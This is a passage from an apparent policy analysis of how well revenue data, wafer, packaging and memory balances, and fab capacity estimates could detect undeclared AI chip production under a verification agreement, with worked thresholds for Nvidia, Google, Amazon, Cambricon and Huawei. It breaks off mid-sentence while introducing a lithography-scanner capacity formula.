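The Blackwell figure is the best test of a published interval, because Epoch AI didn't try to resolve that mismatch fully. The low ends of Epoch AI's quarterly intervals add up to 2.17 million chips, and the high ends to 2.97 million. Adding them this way assumes the error runs in the same direction every quarter, so the real interval for the total should be no wider. Nvidia's figure of 3 million is just above that range. Rounding is unlikely to explain the miss, because Huang gave the number as 6 million dies and, as Epoch AI points out, the head of a listed company is more likely to round down than up.

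One narrow miss is only weak evidence that the interval is too tight. The underestimate is more worrying for verification. If Nvidia had made 3 million chips and declared 2.54 million, the declaration would have matched the estimate exactly, and the 460,000 undeclared chips (about 1.2 million H100e) would have gone unnoticed.

The Hopper estimate looks better, but it was not an independent test. Epoch AI found a programming error that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Correcting it pushed the count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had started. Nvidia's own disclosure is also not entirely clear. Huang said the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's reading of the accounts gives Hopper revenue of about $126 billion, which would mean about 5 million chips at that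 price.

The two Nvidia estimates add up to 6.84 million chips, 2 per cent below the 7 million disclosed. Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, in which case the two errors would partly cancel in the total. An agreement that required one total would then be easier to check than one that required a figure for each model. The errors cancel less in computing power, where the combined estimate is 7 per cent too low, because a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e.

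The Trainium2 estimate was by far the worst. Amazon doesn't break out its spending on the chip, so instead of using revenue, Epoch AI estimated how many Trainium2s were in two large data centres, partly from satellite images, and scaled up using a guess at those sites' share of the total. In its January 2026 table, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. In February, Amazon reported that just over 1.4 million had "landed". Anyone who had checked Amazon's declaration against the January estimate would have counted 1.1 million chips as missing, or about 740,000 H100e.

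Epoch AI resolved the conflict by adopting Amazon's figure. That makes sense for a database meant to give the best available number, but a verifier can't do the same, because the company's figure is the claim being tested. Epoch AI had similarly accepted Nvidia's word when it adjusted its Hopper prices. A verifier would have to leave out those adjustments and work with the wider errors that remained. The current version of Epoch AI's data-centre model for Trainium2 gives 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. That interval contains Amazon's figure, but its top is more than twice its bottom, so Amazon would have to have made more than double what it declared for the test to detect the excess reliably.

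Cambricon is the most encouraging case. Its 2025 annual report gives production of 127,673 units, up 409.84 per cent, which implies production of 25,042 units in 2024. Outside estimates put that year's shipments of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, at 25,000 to 26,000. The match is flawed, though, because the report's sales figures imply that Cambricon sold 38,943 units in 2024, almost 14,000 more than it made. Epoch AI assumes that the extra units were cheap processors for small devices and that all 25,042 units produced were Siyuan 590s, although the report's totals cover every product. The analysts behind the outside estimates don't publish their workings, so some of their information may have come from Cambricon.

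Cambricon's accounts also show how quickly a price can go out of date. Dividing its revenue by its estimated chip sales gives an average price of 46,560 yuan per chip in 2024 and 58,760 yuan in 2025, a rise of 26 per cent. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance, almost the only large buyer in 2024, had negotiated a steep discount. An analyst who used the 2024 price for 2025 would have estimated sales of 139,000 chips instead of 110,000, and might have mistaken the extra 29,000 for undeclared production.

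### The thresholds

Epoch AI models price errors as log-normal, so the rule for skewed intervals applies. True output must be at least the declared output multiplied by the ratio of the interval's top to its bottom for the test to detect the excess 95 per cent of the time. The next table applies that rule to three products in the third quarter of 2025, at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, assuming each company declared exactly what Epoch AI estimated. The estimates and intervals are Epoch AI's, except in the Nvidia row, which adds up its figures for two chips. The thresholds were calculated for this report.

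| Product | Estimate | 90% interval | Undeclared chips caught 95% of the time | Share of declared output | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 888,000 | 758,000–1,042,000 | 332,000 | 37% | 840,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 464,000 | 64% | 430,000 |
| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 27,000–47,000 | 27,000 | 75% | 63,000 |

Nvidia's threshold is the lowest as a share of output but the highest in computing power, because Nvidia produces so much. These intervals are also among the narrower ones in the database. Epoch AI says most of its intervals span a factor of about two. At that width, a producer could make nearly twice what it declared and still have some chance of escaping detection.

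The stricter test from the previous section, which could support an accusation, has a threshold of 4.74σ. That raises the Nvidia figure to 58 per cent of declared output, or about 516,000 chips in the quarter. For the TPU v6e the figure is 103 per cent, so Google would have to make slightly more than double what it declared to reach the threshold.

Even these thresholds may be too low. The interval in the table implies a standard error of about 10 per cent, but the estimates for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips missed by 8 and 15 per cent, which suggests a standard error nearer 13 per cent. That would raise the ordinary threshold from 37 to about 53 per cent. Two misses are too few to establish the true standard error, especially since Epoch AI had adjusted one of the estimates after seeing the actual figure.

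If all of the error were bias, such as a wrong price for the B200, more quarters of data would not lower these percentages. The threshold for all Blackwell chips sold up to October 2025 would still be 37 per cent, or 945,000 chips (2.4 million H100e).

The thresholds also rise as shipments grow. Venkat Somala and Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. If the relative error is the same as for the v6e a year earlier, the threshold is now about 510,000 chips. Because the newer chips are more powerful, that equals 1.3 million H100e, three times the 2025 figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Thresholds in H100e will rise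 with it unless the estimates become more accurate.

Some estimates can't test a declaration, however narrow their interval. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate database of chip components extrapolates Google's shipments in the first quarter of 2026 from the 2025 trend. The estimate would have been the same if Google had doubled its output that quarter and declared only half of it.

### Chips that revenue misses

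A revenue estimate covers only the chips a company sells, so it misses any that the company makes and keeps. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably to sell in China once it had permission to export them. That is about 700,000 H100e, not far below the quarterly threshold for Blackwell. In 2025, Cambricon made about 10,000 more units than it sold, or 8 per cent of its output.

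The balance sheet can fill part of this gap. In January 2026, Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of finished goods, which accounting rules value at production cost. If three quarters of that was AI chips, and each cost about $6,400 to make (Epoch AI's estimate for a B200), Nvidia had roughly a million chips in stock. This calculation requires another guess about which products were in stock, and it would not work for Google or Amazon, whose chips are counted in outside partners' inventory until delivery.

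Other chips are never sold at a market price. Amazon designs Trainium through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs and installs most of the chips in its own data centres. Customers pay to rent computing time, and that revenue doesn't translate directly into a number of chips. Trainium2 also costs Amazon only about $4,000 a chip, by one analyst's estimate, against more than $20,000 for an H100, so an estimate based on Nvidia's price would be far too low. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace as Alphabet Expects 2027 TPU Revenue* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to offer Trainium beyond its own operations, which could give analysts some sales to work from. A state that makes chips for its own ministries would have no such reason to create a public price. Huawei also uses its own chips in its own data centres, and Epoch AI bases its figures for Huawei's output on other analysts' estimates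 instead of company accounts.

Companies can also book chip sales under another heading, even without meaning to hide anything. AMD reports a single revenue figure for its AI chips and ordinary server processors, and Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips made up between about a third and a half of it in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia's accounts are much clearer but still leave some uncertainty. Epoch AI allows 1 to 5 per cent of Compute revenue for software and cloud services. Over the nine months to October 2025, the difference between those two percentages amounts to $4.4 billion, enough to buy about 120,000 B200s.

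### What honest accounts can guarantee

The revenue method assumes that the accounts are true, and the law gives good reason to assume this for companies listed in the United States. An independent accounting firm audits the annual accounts and reviews the quarterly ones less thoroughly. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify each report and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Investors who lose money because of a misleading statement can sue. To hide a large sale completely, a company would usually need its customer to keep false books too, because the seller's revenue is also the customer's expense, as with Broadcom's sales to Google.

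But auditors check a company's finances and don't certify how many chips it sold, so a company could report its revenue correctly and still give a treaty body a false count. Suppose it sells 303,000 B200s at $33,000 each, for $10 billion, but declares only 238,000. An outsider who divides the revenue by the declared number gets $42,000 per chip, which is still within Epoch AI's range, so the price wouldn't reveal the 65,000 hidden chips.

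Executives who commit accounting fraud generally exaggerate sales to raise the share price, and auditors and regulators focus much of their scrutiny on that. A company with undeclared chips would instead want its sales to look smaller, or to look like sales of something else.

The law gives the least protection against false accounts when a company is acting for its government. American securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books, but the head of the responsible federal agency can exempt them on matters of national security by issuing a specific written directive under presidential authority. Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, where Chinese authorities supervise its disclosures, and Huawei isn't listed anywhere. Audited accounts are therefore more useful for detecting chips that a company hides from its own government than chips it hides on its government's orders.

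## Balancing wafers, packaging and memory against declared chips

A company can keep chip sales out of its accounts or book them under another heading, but it can't make the chips without logic wafers, packaging and HBM. A handful of suppliers produce nearly all of these, and analysts estimate how much they produce. An outsider can therefore work out what the declared chips must have used and subtract it from world supply:

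residual = world supply − amount that the declared chips needed

If a producer bought components from the usual suppliers for chips it did not declare, those components are part of the residual.

Epoch AI publishes a calculation of this kind, the AI Chip Components dataset, for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It has no declarations to subtract, so it uses its own estimates, mostly based on revenue, of how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon made. A verifier would have to use the declared numbers instead, because the residual would otherwise leave out chips that a company sold openly but never declared.

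### Where the supply figures come from

TSMC reports its quarterly revenue from logic wafers made with its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes, which leading AI chips use. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which at $20,000 each comes to 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI allows for prices from $17,000 to $22,000, so the true number could be between 364,000 and 471,000. It then scales up to include other manufacturers, assuming TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity. Its 2025 estimates for both processes total 3.83 million wafers.

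TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. A straight line between the midpoints gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. The main source is Nenni's industry forum post *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which labels the 2025 figure as an estimate. SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* repeated it on 3 January 2025, so the supply figure for the end of 2025 is a forecast made about twelve months earlier.

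Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because that is how the industry reports the size of the market. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split the annual total into quarters, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share, as estimated by the research firm Counterpoint. For instance, if SK Hynix sold $3 billion of HBM in a quarter and had half the market, the whole market that quarter was $6 billion.

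### What the 2025 residuals could hide

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers used about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value and 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced logic wafers. The next table converts the remainder of each into an equivalent number of Nvidia B200s.

The memory and yield inputs come from Epoch AI's cost model for the B200. The chip has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each and 192 GB of HBM at a central price of $15 per GB. About 60 per cent of the dies work. Between 65 and 95 per cent of the packages work, and the table uses the midpoint, 80 per cent. A standard formula gives 62 dies of that size per wafer. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the packaging cost at $1,100 per chip. If a CoWoS wafer of the B200's type costs $17,000, that implies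 about 15 good packages per wafer. The chip counts are calculated from these inputs and are not published results.

| | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply in 2025 | 3.83 million | 645,000 | $35 billion |
| Share used by the four designers | 10% | 87% | 90% |
| Residual | 3.45 million | 84,000 | $3.5 billion |
| Needed for one B200 | 1/14.9 of a wafer (62 dies × 60% ÷ 2 × 80%) | 1/15 of a wafer | $3,600 (192 × $15 ÷ 80%) |
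| B200s the residual could supply | 51 million | 1.26 million | 970,000 |
| B200s from 1% of supply | 570,000 | 97,000 | 97,000 |

One per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers is enough to make 570,000 B200s, or about 1.4 million H100e. The lowest and highest yields in Epoch AI's ranges give about 310,000 and 790,000 B200s. If the 150,000 missing chips in the opening example were B200s, they would need 0.26 per cent of the logic supply. Apple probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers' AI chips combined, so slightly lower iPhone sales in one year could free that many wafers without outsiders noticing.

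An analyst could also subtract the phone and PC makers' wafers from the logic residual, but this would reveal 150,000 B200s only if everyone's combined use were known to within a fraction of a per cent. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Wafer Demand by Top 6 Chipmakers, Q1 2026* (2026) tracks advanced-node demand from Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, but even TSMC's total output isn't known that precisely. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimates add up to 1.28 million. The 93,000-wafer difference would be enough to make about 1.4 million chips with dies and yields like the B200's.

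Undeclared chips would be far easier to detect from memory and packaging than from logic wafers. The same 150,000 B200s would need about 1.5 per cent of the year's CoWoS capacity and 1.5 per cent of its HBM, roughly six times their share of logic wafers. A hidden chip needs logic wafers, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits how many could be made. On these figures, the leftover HBM was enough for at most about 970,000 undeclared B200s in 2025, however many logic wafers were spare. The same HBM would be enough for more chips if each used less memory.

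The packaging limit is higher than the table suggests, because Epoch AI counts only TSMC. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecasts 1.313 million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging worldwide in 2026, up 48 per cent. That implies about 890,000 wafers in 2025, some 240,000 more than Epoch AI's figure for TSMC. The extra wafers would be enough for 3.6 million B200s, but few of them seem to have gone into AI chips that year, since DIGITIMES expected only about 8 per cent of high-end accelerators to use packaging from outside TSMC's CoWoS lines. That share may well rise, as TrendForce (2026) reports that the CoWoS shortage has sent customers to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and to Intel's rival technology, EMIB. According to a summary of JP Morgan's research posted on iTiger, analysts expect Amkor to package 400,000 to 500,000 H200s in 2026, all of which a verifier counting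 only TSMC would miss.

### Why leftover components don't prove cheating

Epoch AI labels its residual "Other" and warns against reading it as spare capacity or hidden demand. Some of it belongs to companies that the model doesn't track, which Epoch AI says include Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and Cambricon. Nenni's breakdown of expected CoWoS demand for 2025 gives 2 per cent to Intel, 1 per cent to Xilinx and 3 per cent to unnamed others. If those shares are right, they account for nearly half of the 13 per cent residual.

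Some of the capacity may also have stood idle. A CoWoS capacity figure describes what the lines could process, and a new line takes time to fill. Demand can shift between types of packaging. In mid-2025, according to industry reports that Epoch AI cites, inventory built up in the older type, CoWoS-S, while the type that Blackwell needs remained scarce.

Unsold chips can also create a large residual. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000 to 700,000 finished chips. These chips had used wafers, packaging and memory for months but had brought in no revenue. Until Nvidia announced the write-off, an analyst who counted chips by revenue would have found components for more than half a million chips unaccounted for, although the explanation was innocent. An honest declaration of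 production would have included the H20s and so avoided this problem. But it would not include memory that a company has bought and not yet used, so stocks of loose components could still leave a residual.

The rest is model error, which matters more than in an ordinary estimate because the residual is a small difference between two large numbers. The four designers used about $31.5 billion of the $35 billion of HBM sold worldwide. The $31.5 billion is calculated from assumed prices, and for the B200's memory Epoch AI uses a central price of $15 per GB and a range of $14 to $17. If every price were lower by the same proportion as a drop from $15 to $14, the designers' use would fall by 7 per cent and the residual would rise from $3.5 billion to $5.6 billion. If every price were higher by the same proportion as a rise from $15 to $17, the designers' use would exceed world sales.

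Revisions to the model have a similar effect. In an earlier version, Epoch AI found that the four designers had used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and 12 per cent of advanced logic. That version treated inventory differently and assumed that a logic die leaves the factory 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, whereas the current one assumes 10 weeks. Although nobody had found any new chips, the packaging residual rose from less than 60,000 wafers to about 84,000, a difference equivalent to at least 350,000 B200s.

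Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of the detection threshold. It puts the chance that tracked demand for HBM exceeded world supply in 2025, which could only happen if buyers drew on old stock, at about 5 per cent. If the errors are normally distributed, zero lies 1.645 standard deviations (σ) below the $3.5 billion residual, so σ is about $2.1 billion. The standard test, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and a 95 per cent chance of detection, requires a difference of 3.29σ. That is $7 billion of memory, a fifth of the world market and enough for about 1.9 million B200s (4.9 million H100e).

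For CoWoS, Epoch AI puts the same chance at about zero. If that means less than 0.5 per cent, σ is at most 33,000 wafers and the threshold at most 107,000 wafers, or 1.6 million B200s. Both results assume that the analyst knows exactly how much the untracked but legitimate users took, and the thresholds are higher for anyone who doesn't. A verifier would start from declared chip counts, which would remove the error in Epoch AI's own counts and lower the thresholds, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

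These thresholds are higher than the 945,000 chips that the revenue method gave for all Blackwell sales up to October 2025. But they cover every producer that buys from the same suppliers, including one that sells nothing and publishes no accounts.

### Annual and quarterly balances

Epoch AI trusts its annual residuals more than its quarterly ones, and the first quarter of 2025 shows why. CoWoS capacity was short, and the four designers used an estimated 99 per cent of it. The residual was only about 1,250 wafers, enough for some 19,000 B200s, which appears to leave almost no room for hidden chips. But that residual depends on a supply figure of about 125,000 wafers for the quarter, which was interpolated.

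The supply figure is much less certain than that. The reported capacity ranges put the quarter's supply anywhere between 116,000 and 133,000 wafers. Somebody could have packaged another 100,000 B200s, using about 6,700 wafers, and the total would still have fallen within that range. In a meaningful share of Epoch AI's simulation runs, the four designers used more packaging than existed. A residual near zero in such a quarter is therefore weak evidence that nobody was hiding chips.

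Much of the difficulty comes from timing. Chips enter packaging about eight weeks before they ship, so Epoch AI assigns two thirds of the packaging for a quarter's chips to the previous quarter. The real lag could be six weeks or ten. If a million chips ship evenly over a quarter, changing the lag from six weeks to ten moves the packaging of about 310,000 of them to the previous quarter. These shifts nearly cancel when output is steady, because about as many chips move into each quarter as out of it, but they don't cancel when output grows as fast as it did in 2025.

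Over a full year, only chips near the start or end can be counted in the wrong period. The last quarter of 2025 is a difficult end point for HBM because the four designers appear to have used 97 per cent of supply, and that figure depends heavily on Nvidia's unfinished stock. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of this stock already had its memory, with a range of 55 to 82 per cent. It also takes the size of the stock from a balance sheet dated almost four weeks after the year ended.

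An annual balance makes a sudden purchase harder to detect, because it compares the purchase with a whole year's supply. Memory worth $1.5 billion was a fifth of world supply in the last quarter of 2024 but only 8 per cent for the whole year.

### The memory stockpile of late 2024

A purchase of about that size took place in December 2024, and Epoch AI presents it as evidence that its residuals contain a real signal.

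American export controls had concentrated on logic chips. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the 2022 and 2023 rules did not stop China as a whole from buying advanced memory, and Chinese firms bought it in huge volumes. By the summer of 2024, they expected new restrictions. TechNode's *Huawei and Baidu stockpile Samsung HBM chips as US export restrictions loom* (2024) summarised a Reuters report that Huawei, Baidu and several startups were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters' sources said that China had provided about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

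The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), estimates that Samsung sent 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates. It puts Samsung's total at 11.4 million and the total from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

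In Epoch AI's balance for that quarter, the four American designers used about 64 per cent of the world's HBM, leaving a residual of about 36 per cent, or $2.65 billion. Samsung's 7 million stacks would account for more than half of that residual if they held 16 GB each and sold for $12 to $15 per GB, or $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion in total. In the first quarter of 2025, with the controls in force, the residual fell to 15 per cent.

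Without the reports, however, the December purchases would probably not have stood out. The four designers used only 64 to 68 per cent of HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was already at least 32 per cent in every quarter, and a test for an unusual share of supply would not have flagged the purchases. In dollars, the residual did jump from $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter, but the whole market grew by half between the third and fourth quarters, so the residual would have reached $2.4–2.7 billion even if its share had not changed.

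The residual's high level all year was the better clue. It showed that somebody outside the four designers was buying a third of the world's HBM, and Chinese chip designers were the obvious candidates, but it would not have shown how much they were storing. In 2024 the residual was about 34 per cent of an $18 billion market, or $6.1 billion. The entire stockpile of 13 million stacks was worth $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion at Epoch AI's prices. That leaves at least $3 billion for other buyers and model error, enough to buy the memory for more than 800,000 B200s at 2025 prices.

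The supply estimate also depended on Counterpoint having counted Samsung's sales. Epoch AI derived the size of the market from SK Hynix's revenue and its market share as estimated by Counterpoint. If Samsung had hidden $1.5 billion of sales and Counterpoint had missed them, SK Hynix's share would have looked larger than it was, and Epoch AI would have put the market at $6 billion instead of $7.5 billion and the residual at 19 per cent instead of 36. A seller that hides its shipments can therefore remove them from both sides of the balance.

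Samsung had no reason to hide the sales, because they were legal until the controls took effect. It announced record fourth-quarter memory revenue and credited part of it to higher HBM sales. It also warned that HBM sales would fall in the next quarter, partly because of export controls (The Korea Times, 2025). Samsung made these statements within weeks, whereas Epoch AI launched its components dataset in May 2026.

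Ordinary trade statistics barely showed the surge. Korean chip exports to China rose 8.6 per cent in December 2024, compared with 41.5 per cent for chip exports to all countries, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea's 2024 chip exports surge 43.9%* (2025). Weak sales of other chips may have offset the HBM, or some of the HBM may have been shipped through third countries. The end of the buying was easier to see. Chip exports to China fell 22.5 per cent in January 2025 and 31.8 per cent in February, according to Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump*, which attributed the decline largely to the new controls.

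More detailed export data might have worked better. Soon after the end of January, KED Global published that month's export figures for two SK Hynix plants, covering a category of packaged memory that includes HBM. These exports fell 29.8 per cent from December, or 19.3 per cent after adjustment for working days. Similar figures for Samsung's plants, split by destination, could have shown a December surge soon after it happened.

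### How far the analysts agree

Epoch AI checks its results against other published estimates, and most of them are close.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
| Broadcom's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 (Google only) | 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
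| Four designers' share of HBM by value, 2025 | 90% | 95% (TrendForce) |

The last row shows that estimates can agree closely on the large numbers and still disagree about the residual. For each designer, TrendForce's share of HBM is within three percentage points of Epoch AI's, but TrendForce's shares leave a residual of 5 per cent and Epoch AI's leave 10. Those residuals are equivalent to roughly 490,000 and 970,000 hidden B200s. The two figures for Broadcom may differ because JP Morgan's includes chips for customers other than Google, but JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell.

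These estimates also share sources, so they are not independent. Epoch AI takes its capacity figure for total supply from Nenni's post and checks the result using customer shares from the same post. TrendForce is another of Epoch AI's sources for CoWoS capacity, and all these analysts draw on TSMC's accounts and on reports from the same Asian supply chain. Their agreement is good evidence that Epoch AI's arithmetic is sound, but much weaker evidence about TSMC's real capacity, because a mistaken report from one supplier could affect all the estimates.

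Forecasts for 2026, made with less shared information, differ far more. Morgan Stanley predicted in July 2025 that Nvidia would need 595,000 CoWoS wafers, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). JP Morgan's figure is 700,000. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report of 800,000 to 850,000. At 15 packages per wafer, the lowest and highest forecasts differ by 3.8 million chips.

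TSMC's own capacity is no more certain. DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported a target of 125,000. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. The figures differ partly because TSMC raised its plans as demand grew. A verifier would check a declaration after the year was over, when better figures exist, but Epoch AI's supply figure for the end of 2025 rests largely on a forecast of this kind.

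### China's own suppliers

The balance works best where TSMC and the three large memory makers supply everything and report to investors. China is building a supply chain that needs none of them. Epoch AI has extended the memory side of its method to Huawei, but had to replace most of the reported figures with assumptions.

For CXMT, China's largest memory maker, the paper uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026. It assumes that XMC, a smaller company, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and that Huawei receives 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Its estimate of smuggling, which it calls "highly speculative", is based on the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. It treats any revenue above the usual level as illegal HBM sales and divides it by $15 per GB to get the amount of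 memory.

The stockpile makes the balance harder to calculate, because memory bought in 2024 can go into chips made in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, subtracts what its earlier chips used, and concludes that enough remained at the start of 2026 for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. If Huawei had received 90 per cent, the same calculation would give about 410,000. According to a CSIS report summarised by TrendForce, Huawei may have bought much of its stock through shell companies, so even accurate sales records might not show how much it received.

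A designer can also keep chips out of a memory balance by using a different kind of memory. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and that Huawei could not reach a million chips without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026. Half of those are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful memory instead of HBM. If Huawei declared none of the 950PRs, the HBM balance would not change. The 950PR is less useful for work that needs fast memory, but it still counts in full towards a total measured in H100e.

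Public data on logic wafers and packaging offer little help in checking declared chip output. Patel and colleagues put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, call that figure conservative, and say that only a fairly small part went to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei is also building its own factories, which a count of SMIC's wafers would leave out. For packaging, DIGITIMES reports that the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor has orders from Huawei, but the number of wafers it can process can't be inferred from those orders. Estimates of Huawei's output have accordingly differed widely, even though analysts watch it more closely than any other Chinese chip designer. Patel and colleagues put its output at 805,000 chips for 2025, about four times the reported figure of 200,000 that they dismissed.

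## Looking for a separate hidden factory in equipment, trade and satellite data

A hidden factory can stay out of every company's accounts, and in China it could buy from suppliers whose output outsiders can barely estimate. But it still needs a building and machines, which are large, expensive and hard to move. Whether outsiders could find them depends first on how big the factory has to be.

### How small a hidden line could be

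A target of 100,000 H100e a year for a hidden production line is about a ninth of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and less than half a per cent of its estimate for Nvidia. In Epoch AI's sales data, 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, amount to 460,000 H100e, or about 0.77 each. If the line made similar chips, it would have to produce about 130,000 working ones a year.

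Each 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. If 80 per cent of the packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the line needs 325,000 good dies. A standard formula gives about 80 dies of that size per wafer, and the number of wafers needed depends on the share of dies that work.

Outsiders don't know that yield. The chance that a die has no defects falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same density of defects. By the same rule, the yield of a 665-square-millimetre 910C die would be 0.70 raised to the power 665/137, or about 18 per cent. The 910C's sales record can't be used to check this, because TSMC reportedly made many of its dies. The next table therefore covers yields from 18 to 60 per cent. Its wafer numbers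 are calculated from the inputs above and are not published estimates.

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers a month for 100,000 H100e a year | As a share of 45,000 wafers a month | As a share of 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 14 | 1,900 | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 24 | 1,130 | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 40% | 32 | 850 | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 48 | 560 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The last two columns compare the line with a high and a low estimate of China's advanced production, discussed below.

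A newer design could make the line smaller. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres and about half the computing power of an H100. At the phone chip's defect density, 35 per cent of its dies would work, and the line would need about 820 wafers a month instead of 1,900. But SMIC makes the 950 on a more advanced process, which may produce more defects.

Memory could be harder to hide than wafers. A line making 130,000 910Cs a year would need about 1.3 million HBM stacks, roughly two thirds of the output that Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT in 2026.

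### How well outsiders know the existing lines

A hidden line making 850 wafers a month is small compared with the uncertainty about known factories. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre-class and more advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The growth in 2026 alone would equal the capacity of about 18 such hidden lines.

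Other estimates are far lower. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cites two people who put China's total output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all processes at 28 nanometres and below, so output of 7-nanometre chips alone would be considerably lower. In 2026, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that SMIC had not yet made advanced logic chips at production volume.

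The estimates may differ partly because some are for capacity and others for output, and because analysts define "advanced" differently. SMIC's own descriptions don't help, because the company calls none of its facilities advanced, according to an executive who spoke to Nikkei Asia.

The difference between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month is enough for about 30 hidden lines, each making 850 wafers a month. At a 40 per cent yield, and with enough memory and packaging, those lines could make 3 million H100e a year, more than three times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

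If an analyst treated those two figures as the ends of a 90% interval, with a central estimate of 30,000, the top would be 2.25 times the bottom. Under the rule for skewed intervals, a state that declared 30,000 wafers a month would then have to run 67,500 before the test caught it 95% of the time. The 37,500 hidden wafers a month could supply 4.4 million H100e a year. This result is only illustrative, because two rival estimates are not a proper interval. Even if an analyst knew total capacity to within ±5%, the threshold would be about 3,000 hidden wafers a month, or roughly 360,000 H100e a year.

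### From scanners to a ceiling on output

Machines offer another way to estimate capacity. The most important is the lithography scanner, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers. The American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners out of China since 2019, so SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. To print details finer than one exposure can produce, it exposes the same layer several times. A set of scanners can therefore process at most:

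wafers a month = scanners × hours in a month × share of time running × exposures an hour ÷ exposures per finished wafer

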